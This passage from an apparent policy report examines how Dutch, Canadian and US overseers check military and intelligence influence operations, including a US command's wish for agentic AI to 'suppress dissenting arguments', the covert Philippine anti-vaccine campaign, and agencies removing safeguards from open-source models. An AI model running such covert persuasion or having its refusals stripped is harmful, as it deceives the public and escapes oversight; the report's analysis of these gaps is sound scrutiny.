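A separate committee, the CTIVD, reviews operations while they run and afterwards. According to the CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), its staff have direct access to the services' computer systems and can question employees under oath. Its complaints department hears people dissatisfied with the minister's answer to a complaint and can bind the minister, but the committee's other findings are mostly not binding. In December 2023 the committee told the services that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no proper legal basis. The ministers disagreed, so in February 2025 it took the dispute to parliament. The services have since promised written rules.

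Dutch governments often accept the committee's advice. In 2026 ministers agreed to most of its recommendations on large datasets, according to the government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*.

Under a temporary law in force since July 2024, the Dutch services no longer need the TIB's approval for some steps, such as exploring a computer system before hacking it, when they investigate countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands. The CTIVD can instead issue binding decisions while the operation is under way. The argument for the change is that hackers working for a foreign state can change servers within hours, while a request for approval may take days.

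The law also lets ministers appeal the TIB's decisions to the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court. In the first such case, in May 2025, the Council overturned a rejection because the TIB had misunderstood how much data the minister intended to collect. The TIB now writes much longer decisions in case of an appeal, which has slowed some approvals.

The services used the temporary law in only 70 requests in 2025, or 1.5% of the total. In one of them, the board expected to reject the renewal of an operation that had run for years. It suggested that the service also apply under the ordinary law so that the operation would not have to stop during an appeal, and the board approved the second application straight away. This was probably a sensible way to avoid a dangerous gap in intelligence, but it meant the board was advising a service on how to obtain the board's own approval.

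The Dutch government intends to merge the TIB and the CTIVD into a single body under a new intelligence law planned for 2028. Both bodies want the merger, provided that the new body has binding powers throughout an operation. A single supervisor would know what a service promised when it sought approval and could compare that with what it did.

### Who would see a Dutch influence operation

The TIB reviews only the powers that the 2017 intelligence law assigns to it, such as tapping, hacking and cable interception. It does not review the running of human agents, or the services' separate power under that law to take measures to protect the interests they are responsible for, which in practice means disrupting threats. The services regard disruption as part of their work, and AIVD (2026) devotes a chapter of its latest annual report to using intelligence to prevent and remove threats. If a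 Dutch service used a chatbot to steer a young man away from an extremist group, the TIB would probably see the operation only if it also involved a power the TIB reviews, such as hacking his phone.

The CTIVD has a wider mandate, which covers the lawfulness of everything the services do under the intelligence laws. At the request of a parliamentary inquiry, it investigated whether the services had acted against critics of the government's Covid-19 policy. In a report published in February 2026, it found that the services had never investigated anyone for criticism alone, and that in the cases it examined there were grounds to suspect a danger, for example because people were promoting violence or hatred.

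The same inspectors could ask whether a service had tried to change critics' minds, and could read the messages on its systems. But they would have to judge those messages against a law written mainly for collecting information. The power to disrupt threats comes with little guidance on what a service may tell people or how far it may play on their fears, so inspectors would have to rely on general requirements such as necessity and proportionality. In most cases they could only recommend that the service stop.

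### What the overseers are doing about AI

Overseers have begun to examine AI, mostly as a tool for analysing data. IPCO (2025) announced two documents on AI in its spring newsletter, and it now uses a "Scope of Interest in AI" in its inspections. The scope covers AI that agencies use to apply for warrants, carry out authorised activities, analyse the resulting data or manage how long they keep it, including commercial software with AI features. IPCO's main concern is that AI could make intrusions into privacy larger, faster or deeper.

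Under this remit, inspectors could examine a chatbot that an undercover officer uses to gather information, because the officer's operation needs authorisation, but they would have no obvious reason to examine the same chatbot in an operation that doesn't. IPCO could close much of this gap by asking agencies to report every use of AI to influence people, but if an agency objected, IPCO would need ministers or parliament to extend its remit.

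In September 2025 the CTIVD announced a study of how the Dutch services use AI and automated data analysis. It wants an overall picture of the risks to citizens' rights and freedoms before it decides whether to investigate the legality of particular uses. That aim is broad enough to include manipulation, but the study grew out of the committee's work on how the services manage data, so persuasion may get little attention.

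Germany's Constitutional Court noted in a 2020 ruling that parliament might need to regulate the algorithms used to evaluate intercepted data, so that independent supervisors could in principle understand how the algorithms work. If the same idea were applied to persuasion, an intelligence service would have to keep a chatbot's instructions and conversations, and be able to explain what it had trained the chatbot to achieve.

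The supervisors are small compared with the services. Britain's IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities on a budget of £15.31 million for 2025/26, 4% less than the year before. It has cut its judicial commissioners from 15 to 13 and the days each works from 90 to 80 a year. In 2024 it carried out 393 inspections, including 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. A Technology Advisory Panel of six experts from universities, government and industry helps it understand new systems and joins some inspections. The Dutch TIB had 17 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €2.15 million.

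These bodies need different skills to supervise persuasion than to check interception warrants, which takes legal judgement and some knowledge of networks. Judging whether a chatbot manipulated someone may mean reading long conversations in a foreign language and understanding that person's psychology. An operation with thousands of targets would produce far more text than 17 people could read, so inspectors would have to rely on samples or use AI themselves. IPCO began exploring AI tools for its own work in late 2024 but has ruled out letting them make decisions.

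## Two armies that turned information operations on their own public

Armies also run influence operations, but the Dutch TIB and CTIVD supervise the intelligence services, not the army. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, parts of the Dutch and Canadian armed forces used methods from information operations on people at home without their governments' approval. Information operations is the military's name for influence work and the analysis behind it. The Dutch unit monitored public debate, and there is no evidence that it tried to change anyone's mind. A Canadian command planned to change how the public behaved, and other Canadian units separately monitored people.

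Neither case depended on advanced AI. The Dutch used an ordinary media-monitoring tool, and one Canadian team worked on its members' own laptops.

### What the Dutch centre collected, and on whom

The fullest account of the Dutch case is *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), published in January 2023 by an independent commission of inquiry, the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC. The defence minister had named Harm Brouwer, a former head of the CTIVD, as the commission's chair in a 2022 letter (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*).

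| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March 2020 | The army's commander sets up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre |
| 25 March 2020 | The centre sends out its first report |
| June 2020 | It starts separate weekly reports on disinformation |
| 27 August 2020 | The army stops nearly all distribution outside the defence ministry |
| 15 November 2020 | The newspaper NRC publishes an article about the centre |
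| 27 November 2020 | The minister halts the collection and analysis |
| March 2021 | The ministry's data protection officer finds that it had no legal basis |
| January 2023 | The Brouwer commission reports |

The commander wanted an overview of the crisis so that the army could help civilian authorities. A day later, the head of the army's support command widened the order, telling the centre to write for civilian decision-makers too and to serve as an experiment in "information-driven operations", in which the forces treat information as a goal, a tool and a weapon.

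The centre's first reports gave figures for infections and intensive care beds. Later ones covered arson attacks on 5G masts, pressure on food banks and whether young people were following the rules. The disinformation reports tracked popular stories about the virus, such as those about Bill Gates. On 19 June the centre issued a special report on a demonstration against the coronavirus measures that would take place in The Hague two days later. It produced 87 reports in eight months, and by late August it was sending them to 94 addresses, including the police, several ministries and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security.

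Analysts drew on statistics, news stories, reports from other agencies and comments on the Facebook pages of companies and organisations. One analyst typed search terms into the monitoring tool, which produced word clouds and rated reactions to news stories as positive, negative or neutral. The reports named 50 people a total of 104 times, including members of the government, other politicians, administrators, researchers and people active in the public debate. Some entries recorded their political views. The Brouwer commission found no sign that the centre had searched for particular individuals or kept profiles of them. It thought the centre had processed personal data on a limited scale, but nobody could establish how many people's comments the tool had processed because the data had not been kept.

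All of this was monitoring, and the centre wrote for officials, not for the public, but it also prepared to influence people. In July 2020, after reports about the Canadian plan reached The Hague, a senior ministry official asked whether the Dutch forces were doing anything similar. Staff replied in a memo that the forces were not influencing people at home, but that the centre had prepared to do so in case someone asked for it. Its preparations included the Behavioural Dynamics Methodology, a technique for analysing and influencing audiences. A month earlier, NRC had linked the technique to Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy notorious for its part in the 2016 American election. The memo went no further than the chief of defence.

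### The search for a legal basis

Under the Dutch constitution, the government has supreme authority over the armed forces. The army may therefore support a civilian authority at home only if that authority asks for help and the defence minister agrees. The help must also stay within the requesting authority's tasks and legal limits. The centre never received such a request for its analyses.

Some in the army thought it did not need a request from civilian authorities. They argued that an army that may have to help in a crisis must know what is going on, so the centre was only preparing. The commission rejected this because the centre had sent its reports outside the army from the start, often to answer questions from civilian bodies. It also found it hard to see how stories about Bill Gates related to the army's readiness. Meanwhile, the army tried and failed to get a request from each of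 the counterterrorism coordinator, the police and the regional safety authorities.

No security exemption covered the centre either. The Dutch law that supplements the GDPR exempts the intelligence services, but it exempts the rest of the armed forces only if the defence minister decides to exempt them for a deployment, and no minister had done so. An army that wanted to try a persuasive chatbot at home might find the AI Act easier to avoid, because the Act's exclusion does not require a minister's decision.

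### Lawyers who objected for nine months

In late February 2020, before the centre existed, an army lawyer advised that a unit of this kind would need tasks and powers that only the minister could grant. More lawyers objected in March. Commanders answered that the centre had to work within existing law, and let it continue.

The lawyers and policy officials who had doubts were not on the mailing list. Some spent months trying to arrange a legal basis for work they believed had not started. They found out in July that it had, when an interior ministry official passed one of the disinformation reports to a colleague at the defence ministry.

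Officials then drafted a note to warn the minister, but the ministry's legal director held it back because it did not offer a solution. At a briefing for the minister on 19 August, officials raised concerns about the centre's legal status and promised written details, which they never sent. A week later, senior people from the army and the ministry met to discuss the centre and left with different ideas of what they had decided. Some thought the centre would stop altogether, but the army only cut the mailing list.

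NRC's headline was about the defence ministry keeping watch on its own population. The army had not tried to hide the centre from the newspaper, and the minister, Ank Bijleveld, had approved an interview with its commander. In a press release the next day, the ministry maintained that the centre followed the law, although internal emails show that senior officials already knew it did not. The data protection officer announced an investigation, and Bijleveld stopped the centre's work until it was finished. She later accepted the officer's criticism, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable, and apologised in parliament to the people whose statements the centre had collected.

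In May 2021, parliament called for an independent inquiry. The ministry sent its own timeline of events instead, and the government appointed the commission only after members of parliament insisted.

### What the Brouwer commission concluded

The Brouwer commission held that the army could lawfully set up the centre but not operate it. Operating it meant deploying the army inside the country, which would have been unlawful even if the centre had never handled personal data.

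The commission had some sympathy for the army. Hospitals and local authorities badly needed information in the first months, and the centre's health reports were useful. Staff had tried to avoid personal data by changing search terms, but they came away from a conversation with the army's privacy staff wrongly believing that the monitoring tool processed none. The commission thought someone should have stopped the centre in May or June 2020, when the emergency eased and the centre turned to monitoring disinformation, still without a legal basis. It criticised the army's leaders for not taking the lawyers seriously, and the chief of defence and his deputy for keeping too much distance.

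The military's broader defence was that the rules assume a clear line between war and peace, while hostile states spread disinformation all the time. It argued that soldiers could hardly practise countering disinformation without looking at real social media. The commission agreed that the rules had fallen behind, although it took no position on how serious the threat was. It advised the government to consider new legislation, provided that this did not create a third intelligence service. In the meantime, it suggested, soldiers could train on temporary postings to the military intelligence service, where the 2017 intelligence law would apply and the CTIVD would oversee their work.

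The government's response changed little at first. In an internal note, *Reactie op rapport commissie Brouwer* (2023), officials at the Ministerie van Defensie told the minister that the response had no direct legal effect, though it promised a feasibility study. In 2024 the ministry welcomed a report arguing that the constitution gives the forces a broad mandate to prepare for all sorts of tasks. Such a mandate would support building and training a unit like the centre, but on the commission's reading of the constitution, using the unit on the Dutch public would still require a civilian request and the minister's consent.

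### The Canadian plan

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2020 | A committee of parliamentarians publishes a report on military intelligence about Canadians |
| 8 April 2020 | Canadian Joint Operations Command launches its information operation |
| April 2020 (2 May in another account) | The chief of the defence staff stops it verbally |
| July 2020 | The Ottawa Citizen reveals the plan |
| About six months after the verbal order | A written order ends the remaining activities |
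| September 2021 | The newspaper reports the findings of the Gosselin review |
| April 2026 | CBC News publishes details of a separate review of intelligence gathering |

The Canadian plan went further than anything the Dutch centre did, because its purpose was to influence the public. The Canadian Joint Operations Command ran Operation Laser, the forces' pandemic mission, and wrote the plan into an order supporting it. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2021), a partisan outlet, the command launched the plan two weeks after the forces announced that 24,000 personnel would help with the pandemic. The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, summarised the plan as calling for "shaping" and "exploiting" information to head off civil disobedience and strengthen the government's health messages. It is unclear how much of this reached the public before the plan ended.

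The command, then under Lieutenant-General Mike Rouleau, approved the plan without a request from the government or authorisation from the cabinet. Its commanders did not think they needed anyone's permission, although the forces had already acknowledged that their doctrine on information operations was "aimed at adversaries" and had limited application at home. That limit was weaker than the American one, a statutory ban on military efforts to influence domestic opinion.

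General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, stopped the plan after several advisers questioned whether it was legal and ethical, the Ottawa Citizen reported in *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques*. He then asked a retired major-general, Daniel Gosselin, to find out how the command had launched it without approval.

Gosselin concluded that commanders had seen the pandemic as a unique chance to try out propaganda techniques on the public. VICE's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Salivating Over a Canadian Military Psy-Op Report* quotes his finding that the belief in such operations was "clearly a mindset that permeated the thinking at many levels" of the command. That mindset helps to explain why stopping the plan took more than one order. According to *How Canadian military members violated intelligence-gathering rules during COVID-19* (Burke,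 2026), some of the activities continued for another six months, until Vance put his instruction in writing.

### Canadian monitoring during the same mission

Between March and July 2020, three Canadian units also broke the military's rules on gathering intelligence. The Precision Information Team, based around Toronto, searched Twitter, Reddit, Instagram and Facebook to find out what people thought of the military's work. Its members had no intelligence background and used their own computers because the forces did not have enough laptops. They collected information about Canadians that nobody had asked for and broke the rules by not deleting it immediately.

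They also monitored the Black Lives Matter movement. Commanders reasonably wanted warning of protests that might disrupt Operation Laser or endanger military bases, but the military's reviewers found that some of the analysis had no clear connection with the mission. Organisers pointed out that they had followed the pandemic rules and held no gatherings outside the care homes where soldiers were working.

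A second team, under the same command that drew up the influence plan, wrote more than 50 reports on subjects including political debate about Covid-19. It had orders to create social media accounts for monitoring, but its members deliberately used their personal accounts instead.

CBC News received the review more than four years after requesting it under Canada's access-to-information law.

Wesley Wark, a Canadian national security expert, told Burke that the influence campaign was meant to make people understand the danger of Covid-19, raise support for the military and develop a response to Russian information activities. He still called it a "nonsensical operation". Brett Boudreau, a retired colonel who worked in military public affairs, blamed the monitoring units' rule-breaking on outdated policies, poor organisation and working from home. But he considered the wider attempt to change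 how the military communicates with the public wilful negligence. Defence leaders conceded that the forces had gone too far and damaged public trust.

### What Canadian law allows now

A month before the plan, NSICOP, a committee of members of both houses of parliament, had pointed out a gap in the law. Its *Special Report on the collection, use, retention and dissemination of information* (2020) examined how defence intelligence handles information about Canadians. The committee's chair reported to the attorney general that the military had failed to comply with the Privacy Act. The committee also urged the government to pass a law on defence intelligence, including what the military may collect about Canadians. By April 2026 the government had not passed one, and Wark said a "legal vacuum" remained.

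The military may nevertheless collect publicly available information from the internet for intelligence purposes. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which reviews Canada's security activities, confirmed this in a review reported in CityNews' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* (2026). But NSIRA also found that the military does not systematically record which approved operation it is collecting each piece of information for, and cannot adequately demonstrate that it needs to collect information about Canadians. The Toronto team's work on Black Lives Matter had similar problems six years earlier. The review concerned collection, so it does not settle what the military may say to Canadians online.

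### Which checks worked

Lawyers and advisers inside the military saw the problem first in both countries. In Canada they reached Vance, the one officer who could stop the plan. He ordered it stopped within weeks, before the press knew about it, though the order did not fully take effect until he put it in writing. In the Netherlands the lawyers and advisers were also right, and much more persistent, but they could not get a full account of the problem to the minister. Internal advice seems to work only if someone with the power to stop an operation hears it and wants to act on it.

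The press succeeded where the Dutch lawyers had failed. The ministry's officials already knew most of what NRC reported, but after the article the minister could no longer leave the matter with them. In Canada, the Ottawa Citizen reported on the plan after it had officially ended, but the reporting made the plan public and led to further inquiries. The researcher Emma Briant, who had investigated the firms that trained Canadian information officers, counted four in *Investigations Conclude*.

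Data protection law gave the Dutch critics a clear breach to point to and an independent official to establish it, but only after the newspaper had drawn attention to the centre. It would also be less useful against influence than against monitoring, because an army could post anonymous messages to the whole country without handling much personal data. The Dutch constitutional rule that the army may not deploy itself would cover that case, and unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it does not require proof of harm. But a minister can approve a deployment, so the rule makes a politician responsible for the operation without settling whether manipulation is acceptable.

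No parliament or outside oversight body detected either operation. The Dutch parliament later forced the independent inquiry. The Canadian committee had identified the missing law beforehand, but its warning concerned intelligence collection, and the government did not act on it.

Both operations also involved many people. Over time, 151 people worked in the Dutch centre, and its reports went to dozens of offices, which is how one reached an official who knew it should not exist. Officers running persuasive chatbots would need far fewer colleagues and would have no reason to circulate the conversations, so lawyers would have fewer chances to object and journalists would have fewer chances to hear about it.

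## The United States: rules for military and covert influence using AI

American law bars the military from spending money on propaganda inside the United States, a firmer limit than the Canadian forces had in 2020. Abroad, the military may secretly try to influence people, and it wants to use AI to do so. The rules mostly determine who approves an operation, which members of Congress are told about it, and whether Americans may be targeted. They put few limits on how far an AI system may deceive or manipulate foreigners.

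### The request for AI that runs influence operations

US Special Operations Command coordinates much of the military's effort to influence foreign audiences. In August 2025, Biddle reported on a list of technology that the command hopes to buy within five to seven years. The list includes "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, "to increase the scale of influence operations". The command was also interested in teams of language models with specialised roles. For example, one model might follow what people are discussing while another writes replies.

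The command wanted a purpose-built program because, in its view, online debate moves too fast for soldiers to keep up with. It hoped to use the program to "control narratives and influence audiences in real time" and to "suppress dissenting arguments". Its spokesperson, Dan Lessard, told Biddle that the command develops and uses all its AI under the Defence Department's Responsible AI framework, which requires human oversight and decision-making. He said its online influence work complies with American law and does not target the American public.

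The promise of human decision-making is hard to reconcile with the request. If soldiers are too slow to join an online debate, they are also too slow to check every message the AI sends. They could still approve a campaign's goals, set its limits and read samples of its output, which may be all Lessard meant.

The Pentagon was also struggling to carry out the framework. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The council that coordinates the framework did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, the month Biddle published Lessard's statement. By February 2026 the responsible office had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the framework's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. Officials told the auditors that other work had taken priority,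 including guidance on generative AI. The audit covered the whole department, so it does not show how well the command supervises its own systems.

### Who approved the Philippine vaccine campaign

The best-documented case of how the U.S. military approves covert influence work predates these tools. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to spread doubts about Chinese vaccines, masks and test kits. Reuters exposed the campaign in June 2024, and Interaksyon also ran the report as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024).

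The accounts' main target was Sinovac, the first Covid-19 vaccine available in the Philippines. A Brazilian trial found that two doses prevented 51% of symptomatic cases and all severe cases, according to a World Health Organization assessment quoted by Common Dreams. Other posts exploited Muslims' fear that the vaccine contained pork gelatin. Democracy Now! reports that a senior officer told Reuters the aim was to "drag China through the mud". The Pentagon defended the campaign as a response to China, which had falsely blamed the United States for spreading the virus.

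The military once needed the State Department's approval for propaganda abroad. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the department when competing with China and Russia, according to *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024). At least six senior State Department officials opposed the anti-vaccination campaign in the Philippines, but because of Esper's order they could not stop it. Diplomats warned that "stooping lower than the Chinese" could damage an already fragile partnership with Manila, according to Think Global Health.

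Social media executives also complained, and warned the Biden administration soon after it took office in January 2021. The campaign continued for some months until the White House banned the anti-vaccine messages that spring. Nobody knows how many Filipinos refused a vaccine because of the messages.

Filipinos learned of the campaign three years later. Their Senate opened a hearing, and the Pentagon sent a reply dated 25 June 2024. Neither government published the reply, but it became public when Harry Roque, a former presidential spokesman, described it on a podcast, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). The Pentagon called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities" and claimed to have "vastly improved oversight and accountability" of information operations since 2022, The Express Tribune reported. The Pentagon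 had reviewed its covert online work that year after Facebook and Twitter removed networks of pro-American fake accounts. Outsiders have had few ways to check whether oversight improved.

The campaign apparently had the approvals it needed, and the people who foresaw the damage could not veto it. Esper's order would not require further approval to replace the campaign's operators with AI agents, though the same commander could then reach many more people.

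### What the statutes cover

Four laws matter most, and each binds different parts of the government.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action statute (1991) | Mainly the CIA | Requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress, and bans operations intended to influence American politics, policies, opinion or media |
| Smith-Mundt Act (1948, amended in 2012) | The State Department and the government's foreign broadcasters | Bans spending to influence public opinion in the United States |
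| Military propaganda ban (2009) | The Defence Department | Bans spending on publicity or propaganda within the United States unless a law authorises it |
| Section 1631 of the defence act for 2020 | The Defence Department | Affirms its power to run clandestine information operations and requires quarterly briefings to Congress |

Covert action means an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Before the CIA can begin, the president must sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The congressional intelligence committees normally receive the finding in advance, but in exceptional cases the president may tell only eight senior members of Congress. A finding cannot authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a federal statute, but no judge reviews it.

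In December 2019, Congress classified clandestine military information operations as "traditional military activities", which do not count as covert action. The military can therefore run a network of fake accounts with authorisation only from the defence secretary, whereas the CIA needs the president's signature. The Reuters report *Pentagon Ran Secret Campaign To Smear China's Covid Vaccine* linked the law to a secret order by Mark Esper, then defence secretary.

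Congress had a defensible reason for the law. Officers had been unsure whether answering Islamic State or Russian propaganda online would count as covert action, and requiring a presidential finding for each reply would have been unworkable. But the law also covers operations away from any fighting whose only purpose is influence, even in a treaty ally at peace, as the Philippines was.

The quarterly briefings cover all clandestine information operations, but the defence committees receive them after the event and in closed sessions. Congress also depends on what officials choose to include. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses AI to draft some of its required reports to Congress. It owed about 1,400 in 2020, and one official said AI had cut the work on a report from 200 hours to five. Faster drafting is welcome if officials still check the contents, but it does not prevent them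 from omitting information.

The military's ban on propaganda at home comes from the 2009 law, which restricts spending. People often cite the Smith-Mundt Act as the ban on government propaganda at home, but its 2012 amendment states that the Act's limit on influencing public opinion applies only to the State Department and the Broadcasting Board of Governors. The amendment also let Americans receive programmes made for foreign audiences, such as Voice of America broadcasts.

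Spending bans can be effective against hidden messages. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken a similar ban by getting supporters to post a message it had written, because their followers could not tell who wrote it. The message was an ordinary appeal for clean water, and the GAO did not need to prove that it harmed anyone, whereas the EU's ban on manipulative AI depends on significant harm. An American rule against undisclosed government authorship would cover most of what a covert chatbot does, but it does not apply abroad.

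### Messages that reach Americans

Both the covert action statute and Pentagon policy depend on the intended audience. An operation aimed at foreigners stays lawful if Americans see it, which is hard to prevent on the internet, as Biddle notes. Reuters found no evidence that the Philippine campaign targeted Americans. But the campaign posted on X, where anyone could read it, and more than 1.5 million people in the United States speak Tagalog, a main Philippine language, at home.

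US government propaganda aimed at foreign audiences was reaching Americans before social media. A Senate committee led by Frank Church found in 1976 that CIA propaganda planted abroad had reached American readers through the foreign press. The Pentagon's 2003 *Information Operations Roadmap*, which Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved, acknowledged that Americans were increasingly consuming messages meant for foreign audiences. The Pentagon wanted clearer boundaries but had no reliable way to keep the two audiences apart.

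AI adds two ways for influence operations aimed abroad to reach Americans. A chatbot that searches the web may repeat a planted story to an American who asks about the subject, as Google's and Microsoft's tools did with the fake video about a Texas candidate. An AI agent that chooses its own conversations might also engage Americans directly. If an operator told it to reply to the accounts most critical of an American base in Okinawa, some of those accounts would probably belong to Americans. The operator would not have intended to influence them, so it is unclear whether anyone would have broken the law.

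A commander could reduce the problem by making the system check an account's likely location and language before replying. Such filters make mistakes, so someone would have to decide how many Americans an operation may reach before it has to stop, and none of the four statutes sets that number.

### What the 2024 memorandum restricted

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. Most of its detailed rules were in an accompanying White House document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which banned nine uses of AI. For example, agencies could not use it to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. None of the bans mentioned influence operations.

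One of the framework's prohibitions could still have limited manipulation, because it barred agencies from using AI to infer people's emotional states from data about them without a "lawful and justified reason". This would cover a chatbot that infers from a young man's messages that he is frightened. But a commander could have argued that a lawful military operation was reason enough, and the framework provided no outside judge to decide whether it was.

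The framework also had rules for "high-impact" AI, which included systems whose output was the main basis for actions that could endanger democratic values, human rights or international norms. An autonomous propaganda system could fit that description, although the framework's examples did not include one. The agency would have had to assess the system's risks, test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Senior leaders had to approve uses that could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy, the kind of damage the diplomats had feared in the Philippines.

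These were internal controls that nobody outside the government could enforce. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the requirement would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had to list their high-impact systems every year and publish the number of waivers. NSM-25 was still formally in force in August 2025, and the command's interest in AI propaganda did not obviously conflict with it.

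### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump replaced NSM-25 and its guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy the most advanced models from several suppliers. In place of the nine bans, it forbids them to develop or use AI to "censor free speech" or "embed ideological bias", or for unlawful or unauthorised surveillance.

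The bar on censorship comes closest to covering the command's plan. Using hundreds of AI accounts to bury a foreign journalist's posts under abuse, with the aim of suppressing dissenting arguments, could reasonably count as censoring free speech. But adding messages to a debate is usually different from removing someone else's, and a fake account that argues politely would not censor anybody.

The administration's earlier measures suggest that the bar on ideological bias is too narrow to cover propaganda, even though propaganda is biased by design. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, lists a 2025 order against federal use of models with built-in "ideological biases or social agendas", which concerns what a model tells the officials who use it. The surveillance clause covers only surveillance that is already unlawful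 or unauthorised, so it adds little protection for a foreigner whom an agency profiles under its existing powers.

The fact sheet also includes a promise not to use AI to "conduct unlawful surveillance against the American people". The phrase "against the American people" may apply only to surveillance, but the memorandum's other protections also refer to the Constitution and to American citizens' privacy. So persuasion aimed abroad is probably outside all three bans. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* notes that the memorandum does not define the banned uses or explain how anyone would enforce them. Like the 2024 framework, the memorandum creates no rights that a person could enforce in court.

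EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that nothing in NSPM-11 replaces the old framework's concrete steps. The privacy group also criticises the memorandum's references to citizens, because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. The first objection is fair if applied only to the memorandum itself, but NSPM-11 also orders agencies to write further rules.

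Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees more continuity than change. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he welcomes the emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it. For influence operations, the practical loss is probably modest, since the old rules never named them. But those rules included a procedure, now gone, that could have forced a senior official to write down the risks before an operation began.

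### Which follow-up rules exist

NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until early September, to produce three documents: an updated directive on autonomous weapons, a classified annex, and a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The governance policy would matter most for persuasion. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security standards for classified and military computers, have to write it and should follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate".

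No such policy appears to be public, though officials may have issued one in secret. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* reorganises the same committee, but it deals with cybersecurity. A new weapons directive, however strict, would not apply to influence operations, because it would cover systems that select and attack targets with force, not systems that send messages. An officer planning an AI influence operation therefore has to rely on the statutes, the department's older policies and a general instruction to respect civil liberties.

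### AI suppliers as a check

AI companies can refuse to let a government use their models for propaganda. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid covert influence operations in their general terms and enforce those terms against users linked to foreign states. In 2024 Anthropic said it could adjust its rules for selected government agencies, for instance to allow analysis of foreign intelligence, but would keep its restrictions on disinformation campaigns.

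The dispute that followed was about other uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. During contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models for either, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. The case was in federal court by September, and many agencies were still using Claude.

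Clandestine influence operations abroad are lawful under the 2019 statute. The Pentagon's wording, which covers all lawful purposes, would therefore let it use a company's AI for them unless the contract excludes them. In May 2026 the Defence Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet does not include their terms.

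NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may keep such a supplier for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report the exception to the White House within 30 days.

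It is less clear how this applies to a model trained to refuse certain requests. If a commercial chatbot declines to write posts in the name of an invented Filipino nurse, the company has arguably prevented a use. Its defenders could say that the government bought the model as it was and that refusing a request doesn't disable anything. An update that made the model refuse more often would probably need approval. An agency can also avoid the dispute by using open-source models, which the memorandum encourages it to adapt and whose safeguards its own engineers can remove.

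The government's main reason is that the elected president, not an AI company's unelected managers, should direct the armed forces. The second is dependability, because a supplier that could switch off a system during an operation might get soldiers killed. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, adds in his half of the commentary with Horowitz that the government relies on technology it did not build and cannot replicate. A ban on remote shutdown directly addresses that problem.

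Both reasons are strong in disputes about missiles but weaker for covert persuasion, which seldom fails in a way that kills troops. Voters also cannot control an operation they never hear about, and they learned of the Philippine campaign only after three years. Social media companies noticed that campaign before the public did, and their warnings reached the White House, which later ended it. An AI supplier could play a similar part without the power to shut the system down, if it could see how the military used its model and was free to report abuse. On a classified network, it may be unable to see how the model is used or to report abuse.

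It has also become harder for federal contractors to inform Congress. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered them to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch. They must withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to a notice published alongside Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The government can reasonably protect confidential advice, but the order lets the agency under scrutiny help decide what its contractor may disclose.

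Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits on military AI, so that they do not depend on a company's terms or the executive's reading of the law. He wants lawmakers to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the annual defence and intelligence bills. They could add a rule on AI influence operations in the same way, but his proposals do not include one.

### What the surveillance court and the privacy board can review

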